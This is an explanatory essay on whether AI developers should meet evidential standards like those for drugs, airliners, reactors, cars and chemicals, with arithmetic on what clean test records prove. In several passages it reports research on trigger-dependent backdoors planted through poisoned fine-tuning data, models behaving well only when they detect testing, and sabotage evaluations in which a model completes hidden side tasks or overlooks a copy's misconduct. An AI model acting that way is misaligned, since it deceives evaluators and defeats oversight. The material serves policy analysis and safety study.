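# Should AI Meet the Same Evidential Standards as Other Regulated Technologies?

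## What does it mean to hold AI to an evidential standard?

Lawmakers, researchers and companies disagree about what developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems should have to show about their systems' safety before releasing them. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the government was studying an order that would allow new AI models to be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) objected that even developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate the models' failures, and saw no clear way for a government programme to certify a model as safe.

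A company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medicine. Comparing AI to medicine therefore brings in three requirements at once. The company has to produce evidence, produce it before the sale, and persuade a regulator with it. A government could adopt any one of these without the others, and people who argue about "proof" often have different ones in mind.

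### The four parts of a standard

An evidential standard is what someone must show about a product's safety. A full description includes who must show it, how convincingly, when, and how much risk may remain.

The "who" is the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence. Whoever bears it loses if the evidence is missing, so it matters most when little is known. Premarket review like the FDA's puts the burden on the manufacturer. Where the law acts only after harm, the public and enforcement agencies have to find the harm themselves, as the AI Now Institute points out in *What Does the FDA Do*. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, describes the same contrast as a difference in default assumptions: aviation engineers assume a system is invalid until someone demonstrates otherwise, while AI companies deploy a system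 and assume it is valid until something goes wrong. Several researchers have proposed moving the burden to AI developers. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), their shared reason is that developers know more about their models than regulators do.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. Civil courts usually require that a claim be "more likely than not", while a safety regulator may require near certainty. Regulation also differs in timing. Ex ante rules, such as licensing and required testing, apply before harm occurs, while ex post measures, such as liability, recalls and penalties, follow it. Regulators can also set the acceptable remaining risk as a number. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, gives illustrative limits of 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock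 from automation. These figures have no time period, which a working rule would need, because a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year allows about ten times as much risk over a decade as a limit of 1 in 100,000 per decade.

Infant cribs, one of the everyday products for which regulators often want positive evidence of safety, can illustrate the parts of an evidential standard. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a maker must show before sale, with 95 per cent confidence, that the side rail gives way under a set load in no more than 1 crib in 1,000. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that a random sample of *n* cribs has no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The maker therefore needs a sample for which 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> is below 5 per cent, which means testing about 3,000 cribs with no failures.

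Changing one part of the rule at a time shows what each part does. If the regulator requires only 50 per cent confidence, a rough counterpart of "more likely than not", the maker needs to test 700 cribs; at 99 per cent, it needs 4,600. If the confidence stays at 95 per cent but the limit drops to 1 failure in 100,000, the sample grows to about 300,000, which may be more cribs than the maker will ever sell. If the burden shifts to the regulator, an untested crib stays in the shops, whereas the original rule would have kept it out. If the burden stays with the maker but the evidence is due only after a rail breaks, the cribs go on sale at once and are in effect tested by the first families to buy them.

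A government can also leave parts of the standard undefined. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, complained that during the American reviews of mid-2026, companies withheld models and then released them, and no one knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against pre-approval, raises a similar problem with the words "proven safe", since somebody has to define safety and decide how long proving it may take.

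### Alignment, frontier models and what a test can show

Most of the rules in dispute concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually identify them by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the American executive order of June 2026, instead uses a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities and makes participation voluntary.

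An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes misalignment from misuse and accidents. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions. In an accident, the system fails to work as designed. A misaligned system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command did not capture what people wanted.

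Safety therefore covers more than alignment. Hassett was reacting to Mythos, a model from Anthropic that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, as Federal News Network reported in *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). A model that breaks into a bank because a thief told it to is doing what its user intends, so a proof that it follows its users' intentions would not show that the bank is safe from it.

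A single failure disproves the claim that a model is always safe, but no number of passed tests can prove it. The same is true of cribs. If the permitted failure rate were zero, no sample would be large enough to show that the cribs met it. AI models pose a further problem because the untested situations vary enormously and a small change in wording can affect how a model behaves.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can get a clean score on standard questions and still have a defect that one word can bring out. The researchers gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o further training on a set of recipes. A fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. They then asked it ordinary questions and counted the misaligned answers. The model gave none to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7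 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It also gave none when asked how to make a quick buck, but the rate was 4.3 per cent when the researchers added "in the maritime industry". An assessor with only the standard questions would have passed this model. The researchers planted the defect themselves and call their set-up small-scale and artificial, so the percentages are no guide to commercial models.

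Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an unintended defect in a tool for predicting sepsis that the software company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, and by the time that information was available, the prediction was no longer useful.

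More tests of the same kind do not always help. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains why formally. Let θ describe how a model would behave in every situation. Under a fixed programme of tests, each θ yields a probability distribution *P*<sub>θ</sub> over the results that testers can see. Suppose a model described by θ₁ behaves well everywhere, while one described by θ₂ behaves well only where something in the prompt suggests a test. If *P*<sub>θ₁</sub> = *P*<sub>θ₂</sub>, no analysis of the results can tell the two models apart, however many results the testers collect.

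The theorem applies only if the model can pick up cues that go along with testing, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and the testers are working from its behaviour alone, without access to its internals. Santos-Grueiro accepts that testing can find concrete failures and bound behaviour within the tested range, and treats passing as necessary but not sufficient evidence of alignment. A crib, unlike such a model, cannot recognise the test rig, so a random sample of cribs is a fair guide to the others. The same arithmetic applies to an AI system only if the tests resemble real use and the system behaves in them as it does elsewhere.

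Careful testers state the limits of their findings. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether models tend to sabotage safety research. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes the results as "some evidence" against this tendency. The tests could miss a model that sabotages only when it is highly confident of escaping detection, or only in settings the institute did not try. The institute also expects more capable models to recognise its tests more easily.

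### Equal treatment, and the reply

The equal-treatment argument is that AI developers should not have to prove more than makers of other regulated technologies do. The strongest case for it is that nobody has proved any drug, aircraft or reactor safe in every situation, and regulators do not demand such proof. They accept products whose known risks are low enough, and society relies on liability, recalls and other defences for the rest. Requiring proof that AI models are aligned before release would hold AI to a standard that no other technology meets. Since no developer could meet it either, the rule would amount to a ban, and delay also harms people. As an example, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. Castro (2026),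 in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, goes further and rejects the comparison with medicine. Castro argues that AI models are information products, closer to software or publishing, where the law imposes liability after harm and requires no permission beforehand.

Those who want more evidence before release can accept the principle of equal treatment and draw the opposite conclusion. In nuclear power and aviation, companies must show before operation that their risks stay below an acceptable level. Most AI developers have had no comparable duty, so equal treatment would require more evidence than they now provide. *Affirmative safety* proposes requiring this kind of evidence, though not absolute proof, before release. On this view, ignorance is no excuse, because a poorly understood part of a system is itself a source of risk. The proposal quotes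 the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Earlier flights had survived erosion of the seals, but he argued that this guaranteed nothing about the next flight unless somebody completely understood the erosion. If nobody can yet produce evidence for a system that might do harm on a very large scale, the developer should wait until somebody can.

### Proof, bounded risk and reasonable care

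The critics object to a demand for proof, but *Affirmative safety* calls for something else. A developer who calls a model safe could be making any of the following claims, and evidence for one may do little to support another.

| Claim | What the claim is about | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a proof that the model is aligned | The model, in every situation | A mathematical argument that also covers inputs nobody tried | One counterexample, or a gap in the argument |
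| The risk is below a limit | The model together with its safeguards, users and setting | Failure rates, analysis of possible harms, restrictions on access | Signs that harm is likelier or worse than the limit allows |
| The developer took reasonable care | The developer's conduct | Records of tests, warnings and decisions | A precaution that a prudent expert would have taken and the developer did not |

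Existing proofs about AI systems cover narrower properties. The most common kind, certified robustness, shows that small changes to the input will not change a model's output. In 2024, *Affirmative safety* reported few formal guarantees of any safety property for frontier systems.

A claim of bounded risk allows for some failures and does not require the model to be aligned. A developer who doubts a model's alignment might still bring the risk under the limit by keeping the model away from anything important. The British ALARP rule ("as low as reasonably practicable") also requires that a risk be reduced further until the cost of doing so would grossly outweigh the benefit. The hard part is measuring the risk. Levy and Perl (2026) observe in *Bounding the Black Box* that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to pass an assessment, although no established method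 exists for producing quantitative safety evidence. They propose a statistical certificate modelled on aviation.

Some critics think no such method is available for the gravest harms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have neither. This objection damages the case for requiring evidence before release more than the impossibility of proof does, because it applies to the standard reformers actually propose. It is much weaker against limits on failures that testers can count, such as how often a model gives dangerous instructions when asked.

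A standard of reasonable care applies to the developer's conduct rather than to the model's safety. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal study of fault in cases involving AI, describes a "reasonable AI developer" whom courts would measure against a prudent expert in the field. Following industry custom would not always be enough. Once radio receivers were available, tugboat operators had a duty to listen for weather warnings, whatever other operators did. By the same reasoning, a developer whose own safety logs record a danger has a duty to act on them. But a careless developer may release a harmless model by luck, and one who does everything a prudent expert would do may still release a dangerous model if the best available tests are poor. People injured by that dangerous model could then lose a negligence suit.

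## What do other regulated technologies have to show, and when?

American and European law makes very different demands on different products. A drug company spends years collecting evidence before it can sell a pill, while a software company can release an app to millions of people without submitting any evidence. Whether AI developers face the same standard as others therefore depends on which products AI is compared with. Six regimes cover most of the range: prescription drugs, airliners, nuclear plants, cars, industrial chemicals, and ordinary software and consumer goods.

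### Prescription drugs

The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires a company seeking FDA approval for a drug to submit full reports of the studies on whether it is safe and whether it works, along with its composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The FDA must refuse approval if tests show that the drug is unsafe, but also if they "do not show that such drug is safe", or if the agency has too little information to tell.

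Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this arrangement approval regulation, in which the regulator requires tests and can forbid the sale based on the results. Each power supports the other. Firms test more because the regulator's bar for release is higher than their own, and a company that will soon need approval for its next drug has good reason to behave well with its current one. The evidence comes in stages. A developer must send the FDA laboratory and animal results before giving the drug to any person, and it can start human trials 30 days later unless the agency objects. Early trials look for basic toxicity, and later ones measure safety and benefit in patients.

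The statute requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its maker claims. The FDA generally took this to mean two trials. Since 1997 the law has also allowed one trial with confirmatory evidence, and in February 2026 two senior officials made that the default for most drugs, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. Former officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that the statute did not change. In June the agency issued a revised draft of its guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

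The usual threshold for a drug trial is a one-sided significance level of 0.025. If the drug did nothing, a trial would meet this threshold by chance at most 1 time in 40, and two independent trials would both meet it at most 1 time in 1,600. One trial is therefore much weaker evidence than two unless other evidence supports it, such as trials in a closely related disease, results for similar drugs, or good data on how patients fare without treatment.

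The new draft also lets the threshold vary, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). It warns that 0.025 may be too lax for a drug that was unlikely to work to begin with, and allows that a weaker result may be enough where other evidence is strong. A made-up example shows why the threshold might vary. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and that a trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time. At a threshold of 0.025, 90 drugs that work will pass, along with about 22 that don't, so a fifth of the successes are false. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, less than 3 per cent of the successes are false.

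The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) sets no such general threshold for drug safety. All drugs can have adverse effects, so a company demonstrates safety by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients named on the label. The guidance also says that some uncertainty is inevitable, for instance about rare reactions. By the same arithmetic as for the cribs, if none of 3,000 patients develops liver failure, that rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000.

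The FDA accepts more risk from a drug when patients have no other treatment, and less when several safer drugs exist or when healthy people would take the drug to prevent a disease. If the risks seem to outweigh the benefits for patients in general, the agency can still approve the drug for a narrower group or at a lower dose, and it can order further studies after sales begin. Under the U.S. Code, the agency must withdraw approval if new evidence means that the drug is no longer "shown to be safe", even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

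### Airliners

The safety rules for an airliner's systems sort failures by severity and allow the worse ones less often, rather than weighing benefits against risks. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on these rules, gives approximate allowable frequencies. A "major" failure, such as one that adds significantly to the crew's workload, may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" one, which could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, may occur about once in 10 million flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which means multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", with a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour.

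The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each way the aircraft could fail catastrophically. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for all the systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours, and a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives one in a billion hours for each.

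This strict limit still allows some risk. An illustrative fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would fly 75 million hours in all. At one in a billion per flight hour, any particular catastrophic failure would have about a 7 per cent chance of happening in that time. If all 100 failure conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet could expect seven or eight accidents. The FAA's verbal definition is more demanding than this calculation suggests, since it requires convincing evidence that the failure should not be expected during the whole life of all aircraft of the type.

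A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can establish the figure by flying. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components. In one of the FAA's examples, a backup may have failed without anyone noticing, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, while the component it protects fails once in a million hours. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft loses both at a rate of

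1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The calculation is invalid if one event, such as a fire, can disable both parts, so the manufacturer also has to look for common causes of failure. A single failure must not be catastrophic, however rare the manufacturer calculates it to be. This is the closest the aviation rules come to an absolute demand, but the FAA allows exceptions, for example when a theoretical failure is so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen.

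Much of the evidence is not numerical. The FAA treats a calculation that meets the limit as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough, because the inputs and methods are uncertain. It does not think probabilities can feasibly be assigned to mistakes by pilots or mechanics, so specialists judge whether a crew would recognise a problem and have time to act, using simulator tests where necessary. For some evacuation equipment, the FAA could not define scenarios with usable probabilities, so it exempted the equipment from the probability rule and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Aviation regulators therefore faced a version of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that some risks have no well-founded probability, and they still required evidence, but of a different kind.

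A bug in aircraft software is a design mistake that is present from the first flight, so it has no wear-out rate that engineers could use to calculate the chance of failure. The FAA also recognises that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can list all its states, or impractical, because there are too many tests. It therefore accepts "development assurance", which is evidence that the developers worked in a way that catches errors. For software, the usual standard is DO-178C, which requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe in *Catastrophic Liability*. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. The standard has five levels, which require more work the more harm a malfunction could cause. At the top level,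 tests must show that every condition in every decision in the code can by itself affect that decision's outcome.

Meeting the top level does not establish a failure rate of one in a billion. Regulators accept a disciplined process because they cannot directly measure the failure rate. That process depends on people writing down what the software should do and then writing code to do it.

The manufacturer has to prove all of this before the aircraft type is certified. It may propose methods other than those in the guidance, but it has to persuade the FAA that they work. The basic criteria date from 1970. When a design has a novel feature that the rules don't cover, the agency can write "special conditions" for that aircraft. It did this for novel flight controls until the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) brought them under general rules. That revision also moved the American requirements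 closer to the European ones, so a manufacturer faces much the same test under both.

### Nuclear plants

An American power company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it builds a reactor and again before it runs one. The established legal test is "reasonable assurance" that operation will not endanger public health and safety. Much of the evidence is conventional engineering analysis showing that the plant can withstand a prescribed set of accidents. Applicants for newer designs also submit a probabilistic risk assessment, which sets out the ways an accident could start and everything that would then have to go wrong.

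Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, that its backup generators fail 1 time in 1,000 when needed, and that the operators then fail to restore cooling 1 time in 10. This sequence damages the reactor core with a frequency of

1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/200,000 per year.

The analysts do the same for the other sequences and add up the results. *Affirmative safety* cites two NRC benchmarks for judging the totals. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years, and reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to certain risks that the public already faces. If ordinary accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 people a year, the limit for reactor accidents is 1 in 2 million a year. The paper presents the benchmarks as requirements that plants must show they meet. However, the NRC adopted the 0.1 per cent figure as a policy goal, which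 guides its judgement but is not itself the legal test for a licence.

Nuclear regulators set different limits on the risk of core damage. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), which lists risk limits from many fields, gives a limit of once in 10,000 years per reactor in the United States and Japan, and once in 100,000 years in France, Finland, Canada and Russia. If a country had 100 reactors that each just met the American limit, about one core would be damaged per century on average. Core damage doesn't necessarily harm anyone outside the plant, and the limits for a large release of radioactive material are lower.

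The nuclear limit of one core-damage event in 10,000 years of operation is equivalent to one in about 88 million hours. Because it covers all the ways of damaging the core, it is closer in scope to aviation's whole-aircraft objective of one accident in 10 million hours, and it is stricter than that objective. Aviation's figure of one in a billion hours applies only to a single failure condition.

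The nuclear industry also shows why a government might want evidence early. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Kierans and colleagues note, caps the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it. The damage could exceed the cap, so the threat of paying for it afterwards is not enough on its own to keep reactors safe.

### Cars and chemicals

Cars and industrial chemicals allow a cleaner comparison, because Americans and Europeans use much the same products under different rules.

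An American car manufacturer certifies its own vehicles. Federal standards prescribe tests, such as a frontal crash at up to 35 miles an hour in which the forces on a belted dummy must stay below set limits. The manufacturer has to make sure its cars would pass, and then attaches a label saying they comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve the car before sale. It buys some models from dealers and tests them, and it investigates complaints. If it finds that a car breaks a standard or has a safety defect, it can order a recall, and the manufacturer has to fix the problem for free. But if the manufacturer disputes a defect, the government has to prove the defect exists. A car with a hazard that no standard covers therefore stays on the road until somebody notices the hazard and collects enough evidence.

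In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval before selling a car. A designated technical service carries out or witnesses tests on a representative vehicle, and a national authority certifies the type. The manufacturer then has to show that the cars it produces match the approved type. Recalls exist in Europe too. The two systems require broadly similar crash performance and differ mainly in who checks the evidence and when.

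Neither system requires a carmaker to calculate an overall probability of death. Engineers do use numerical targets for electronics. Zamalloa-Chion lists a limit of one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours for the most critical functions, such as the brakes on all four wheels. This limit comes from an industry standard, ISO 26262, and is ten times the rate aviation allows for a catastrophic failure condition.

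The gap between Europe and the United States is wider for chemicals. The EU's REACH regulation of 2006 follows the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply information on its hazards, with more tests required at higher tonnages. From ten tonnes upwards, the company must also assess how the substance can be used safely for people and the environment. Registration is not approval. The European Chemicals Agency checks that each file is complete but examines only some in depth. A company that wants to keep using a listed substance of very high concern, such as certain carcinogens, needs an authorisation. To get one, it must show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

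The American Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 let companies sell chemicals without first showing that they were safe. It left some 60,000 existing chemicals on the market without requiring tests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict one only by showing that its risk was unreasonable. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before production and submit the safety data it already had, but the law required no minimum set of tests. Production could begin after the 90 days unless the EPA acted. The EPA could demand tests, but it first needed some evidence of a possible risk or of large-scale exposure, which is hard to get for a substance that nobody has tested.

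Since Congress changed the law in 2016, the EPA has had to reach a decision on each new chemical, and a company can start production without restrictions only if the agency finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". If the information is insufficient, the agency must restrict or prohibit the chemical until it has more. Before the change, missing information worked in the manufacturer's favor. For chemicals already on the market, the EPA still has to do the risk evaluation, although the 2016 law made it easier for the agency to order tests.

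### Ordinary software and consumer goods

Most consumer goods need no approval. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can set standards for particular products and order recalls. A company that learns of a substantial hazard has to report it within 24 hours. Where no standard applies, a company that makes lamps or garden chairs doesn't have to send the government any evidence before selling them. Children's products, such as cribs, are an exception because an accredited laboratory has to test them against the relevant rules.

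Makers of ordinary software have to show even less. No American agency checks a word processor or a phone game before release, and the licence that users click through usually disclaims most responsibility for defects. The EU is becoming stricter. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require makers of most connected products and software to meet basic security requirements from December 2027, although in most cases they may assess their own compliance.

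Whether software is exempt from review depends on its use. A calculation that needs no review in a phone game has to meet the FAA's requirements in a flight computer and the FDA's in an insulin pump. Castro's comparison of AI models with software therefore leaves open which kind of software a model resembles. Under the stricter regimes, the evidence always covers stated conditions, such as a disease and a dose on a drug's label, an aircraft's approved range of speeds and altitudes, or a reactor design on a particular site. A general-purpose product has no such list of conditions, so the regulator or the developer would have to write one before either could say what the evidence should cover.

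### Why the demands differ

| Product | Who must show what | How convincingly | When | Risk that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs (US) | The company: the drug works, and its benefits outweigh its risks | Controlled trials that would persuade qualified experts | Before sale, with further duties afterwards | Whatever the benefits justify for the patients on the label |
| Airliners | The manufacturer: catastrophic failures are extremely improbable | Calculation, tests and expert judgement; a disciplined process for software | Before certification | About one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition |
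| Nuclear plants (US) | The operator: the plant will not endanger the public | "Reasonable assurance", from engineering and risk analysis | Before construction and before operation | Benchmark of one core-damage event in 10,000 years |
| Cars | The manufacturer: the car meets written standards | Prescribed tests; self-certified in the US, officially certified in the EU | Before sale; in the US, the government checks afterwards | No overall figure; recalls for defects |
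| Industrial chemicals | EU: the company supplies hazard data. US: the EPA judges each new chemical | EU: tests that grow with tonnage. US: no minimum set of tests | Before sale for new chemicals; much later for many old ones | "Unreasonable" risk in the US; adequate control in the EU |
| Ordinary software and consumer goods | Usually nobody | No general requirement | After harm, if at all | Whatever recalls and lawsuits do not deter |

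Some of this variation is easy to justify. The demands rise with the severity of a single failure, which is the explicit logic of the FAA's scale. They also rise when the people at risk had no say. A patient with a grave illness can accept a dangerous drug in the hope of a cure, whereas the neighbours of a reactor did not choose it and may benefit no more than anyone else on the grid. The FDA also considers people other than the patient when a product can hurt them, so for opioids it counts the risk that someone else in the household will take the pills. The demands also tend to be higher where a mistake is hard to undo. A carmaker can replace a faulty airbag and a software company can send out a patch, but nobody can recall a chemical from a river or reverse a birth defect.

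Regulators also ask for what they can measure. According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug approval works partly because the regulator is evaluating an identifiable molecule, can see that the trials are taking place, and knows where most harms are likely to appear. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and toxicologists have good methods for detecting liver damage. The FDA's strict rules thus reflect decades of work on trial methods as well as the danger of drugs.

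These reasons do not explain everything. Road crashes kill tens of thousands of Americans every year, many of them pedestrians and cyclists who did not choose to be near the car, yet manufacturers certify their own cars. Differences in hazard also cannot explain why a car sold in Germany needs an official certificate when an identical car sold in Ohio does not, or why regulators demanded data on a solvent in Rotterdam but not on the same solvent in Houston.

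History explains much of the remaining difference in what regulators require. The 1938 US drug law required evidence of safety, but an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress began requiring the FDA's active approval and, as a 1973 Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw recounts, substantial evidence that a drug works. Congress did not reverse the same default for new chemicals until 2016. Standards can also loosen. The FDA reduced its default requirement from two trials to one without any change in the statute, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months.

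Critics of a demand for proof are right that none of the six regimes requires proof that a product will never fail. Even the Delaney clause of 1958, an unusually severe rule in American food law, does not require makers to prove that a food additive will never cause cancer. The clause applies only once an additive has been found to cause cancer in people or animals, though it then bans the additive however small the risk.

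The claim that AI developers already meet the usual standard is weak, because there is no usual standard. If a company had no good evidence on whether its new product was safe, the FDA would refuse to approve it as a drug, the FAA as an aircraft, and the NRC as a reactor. The EPA would restrict it as a new chemical until better data arrived. As a car, it could be sold in the United States if it met the written standards, even if none of them covered the feature that worried people. As an ordinary app, it could go on sale today. Any of these outcomes would treat AI the same as some other product, so anyone who appeals to equal treatment still has to argue that AI is more like one of these products than the others.

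## Can a developer prove that a model is aligned?

No amount of testing can show that a model will do what people intend in every situation, as critics of a proof requirement correctly argue. But tests can establish an upper limit on how often a model fails, and a developer can calculate how low that limit can go with simple arithmetic.

### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its sessions, and that testers run *n* independent sessions without seeing a failure. By the same reasoning as for the cribs, the highest failure rate they cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence is the one for which

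(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes *n* independent test sessions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The tests are still informative if one session fails, but the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

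Three million test sessions without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model fails in no more than one session in a million. If people use the model for a billion sessions a day, that rate still allows 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion sessions without a failure. In general, to show that a model should fail no more than once during some period of use, testers have to run three times as many sessions as the period will contain. Whether 1,000 failures a day is tolerable depends on how much harm each could do. Giving a wrong train time is far less serious than explaining how to make a nerve agent.

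The same rule applies to machines that run continuously. If a machine fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *T* ≈ 3/λ. Showing that a machine meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would therefore take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine. Ten thousand machines running at the same time would need 34 years.

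Software engineers studied this problem long before anyone proposed licensing language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing could not establish failure rates as low as aircraft software requires. They also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million uses. But confirming independence takes about as much testing as the method was supposed to save. In earlier experiments, separately written programs had often failed on the same inputs.

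Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini took a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should expect after seeing it run for *t* hours without failure. On their analysis, the chance that it will last another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have a 99 per cent chance, it would need 99,000 failure-free hours. Someone who already had good reason to trust the program would need less testing, but most of their final confidence would then come from that earlier reason, which needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining tests with other evidence, such as the quality of the developers' methods, helps but is still not enough. Despite this shortfall, aviation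 regulators accept a disciplined development process in place of a measured failure rate.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers in that models are easy to copy. A million copies running at once would complete three billion hours of testing in about four months. This would be expensive, but it makes the amount of testing a smaller obstacle for AI than it was for flight software, and a smaller obstacle than the assumptions behind the arithmetic.

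### Why the same record means less for AI

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Suppose testers write 3,000 prompts and have a computer reword each one 1,000 times, for a total of three million tests. If the rewording never affects how the model behaves, they have run only 3,000 independent trials, and a record with no failures establishes an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million.

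Somebody also has to notice the failures. If graders catch only 1 in 100, three million apparently clean sessions establish a limit of only 1 in 10,000. A line of code that quietly weakens a security check is easier to miss than a collapsed crib. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. In it, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, assesses Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic had found this model significantly better than its predecessors at completing a suspicious side task unnoticed when researchers told it to, although the company later told METR that flaws in the experiment had probably exaggerated the result. In another set of tests, Anthropic gave the model chances to overlook bad behaviour by a copy of itself, and relied largely on the previous version,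 Claude Opus 4.5, to grade the results. Butler and Finelli's warning about independence applies here, since two closely related models may well miss the same failures.

The tests must also resemble real use. Some users try to make a model fail, and a prompt that gets around its safeguards may be so unusual that no random sample would contain it. Once someone posts that prompt online, thousands of people can use it the same day, so the failure rate depends on what users have learned as well as on the model. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes test results even less representative because the model may behave differently in real use.

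Finally, a clean record applies only to the model version that produced it. METR thought the changes between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 might well be large enough that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but an AI developer may replace its model within months and then has to start counting clean sessions again.

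Developers can manage these problems for some failures. A shop that uses a chatbot to handle refunds can have people check a random sample of real conversations, then estimate an upper bound on how often the chatbot promises money the shop doesn't owe. This works because the sample represents actual use and the people checking it know what a mistake looks like. The method is much weaker for failures that are rare and hidden, and useless for a failure that would happen only once.

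### What the proposals ask for

Most researchers with detailed proposals want something closer to drug approval than to literal proof. One of the illustrative limits in *Affirmative safety* is a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons become a major global security risk. Nobody could test that limit by counting outcomes, because that would require releasing the model in 300,000 separate worlds and seeing no such weapon result in any of them.

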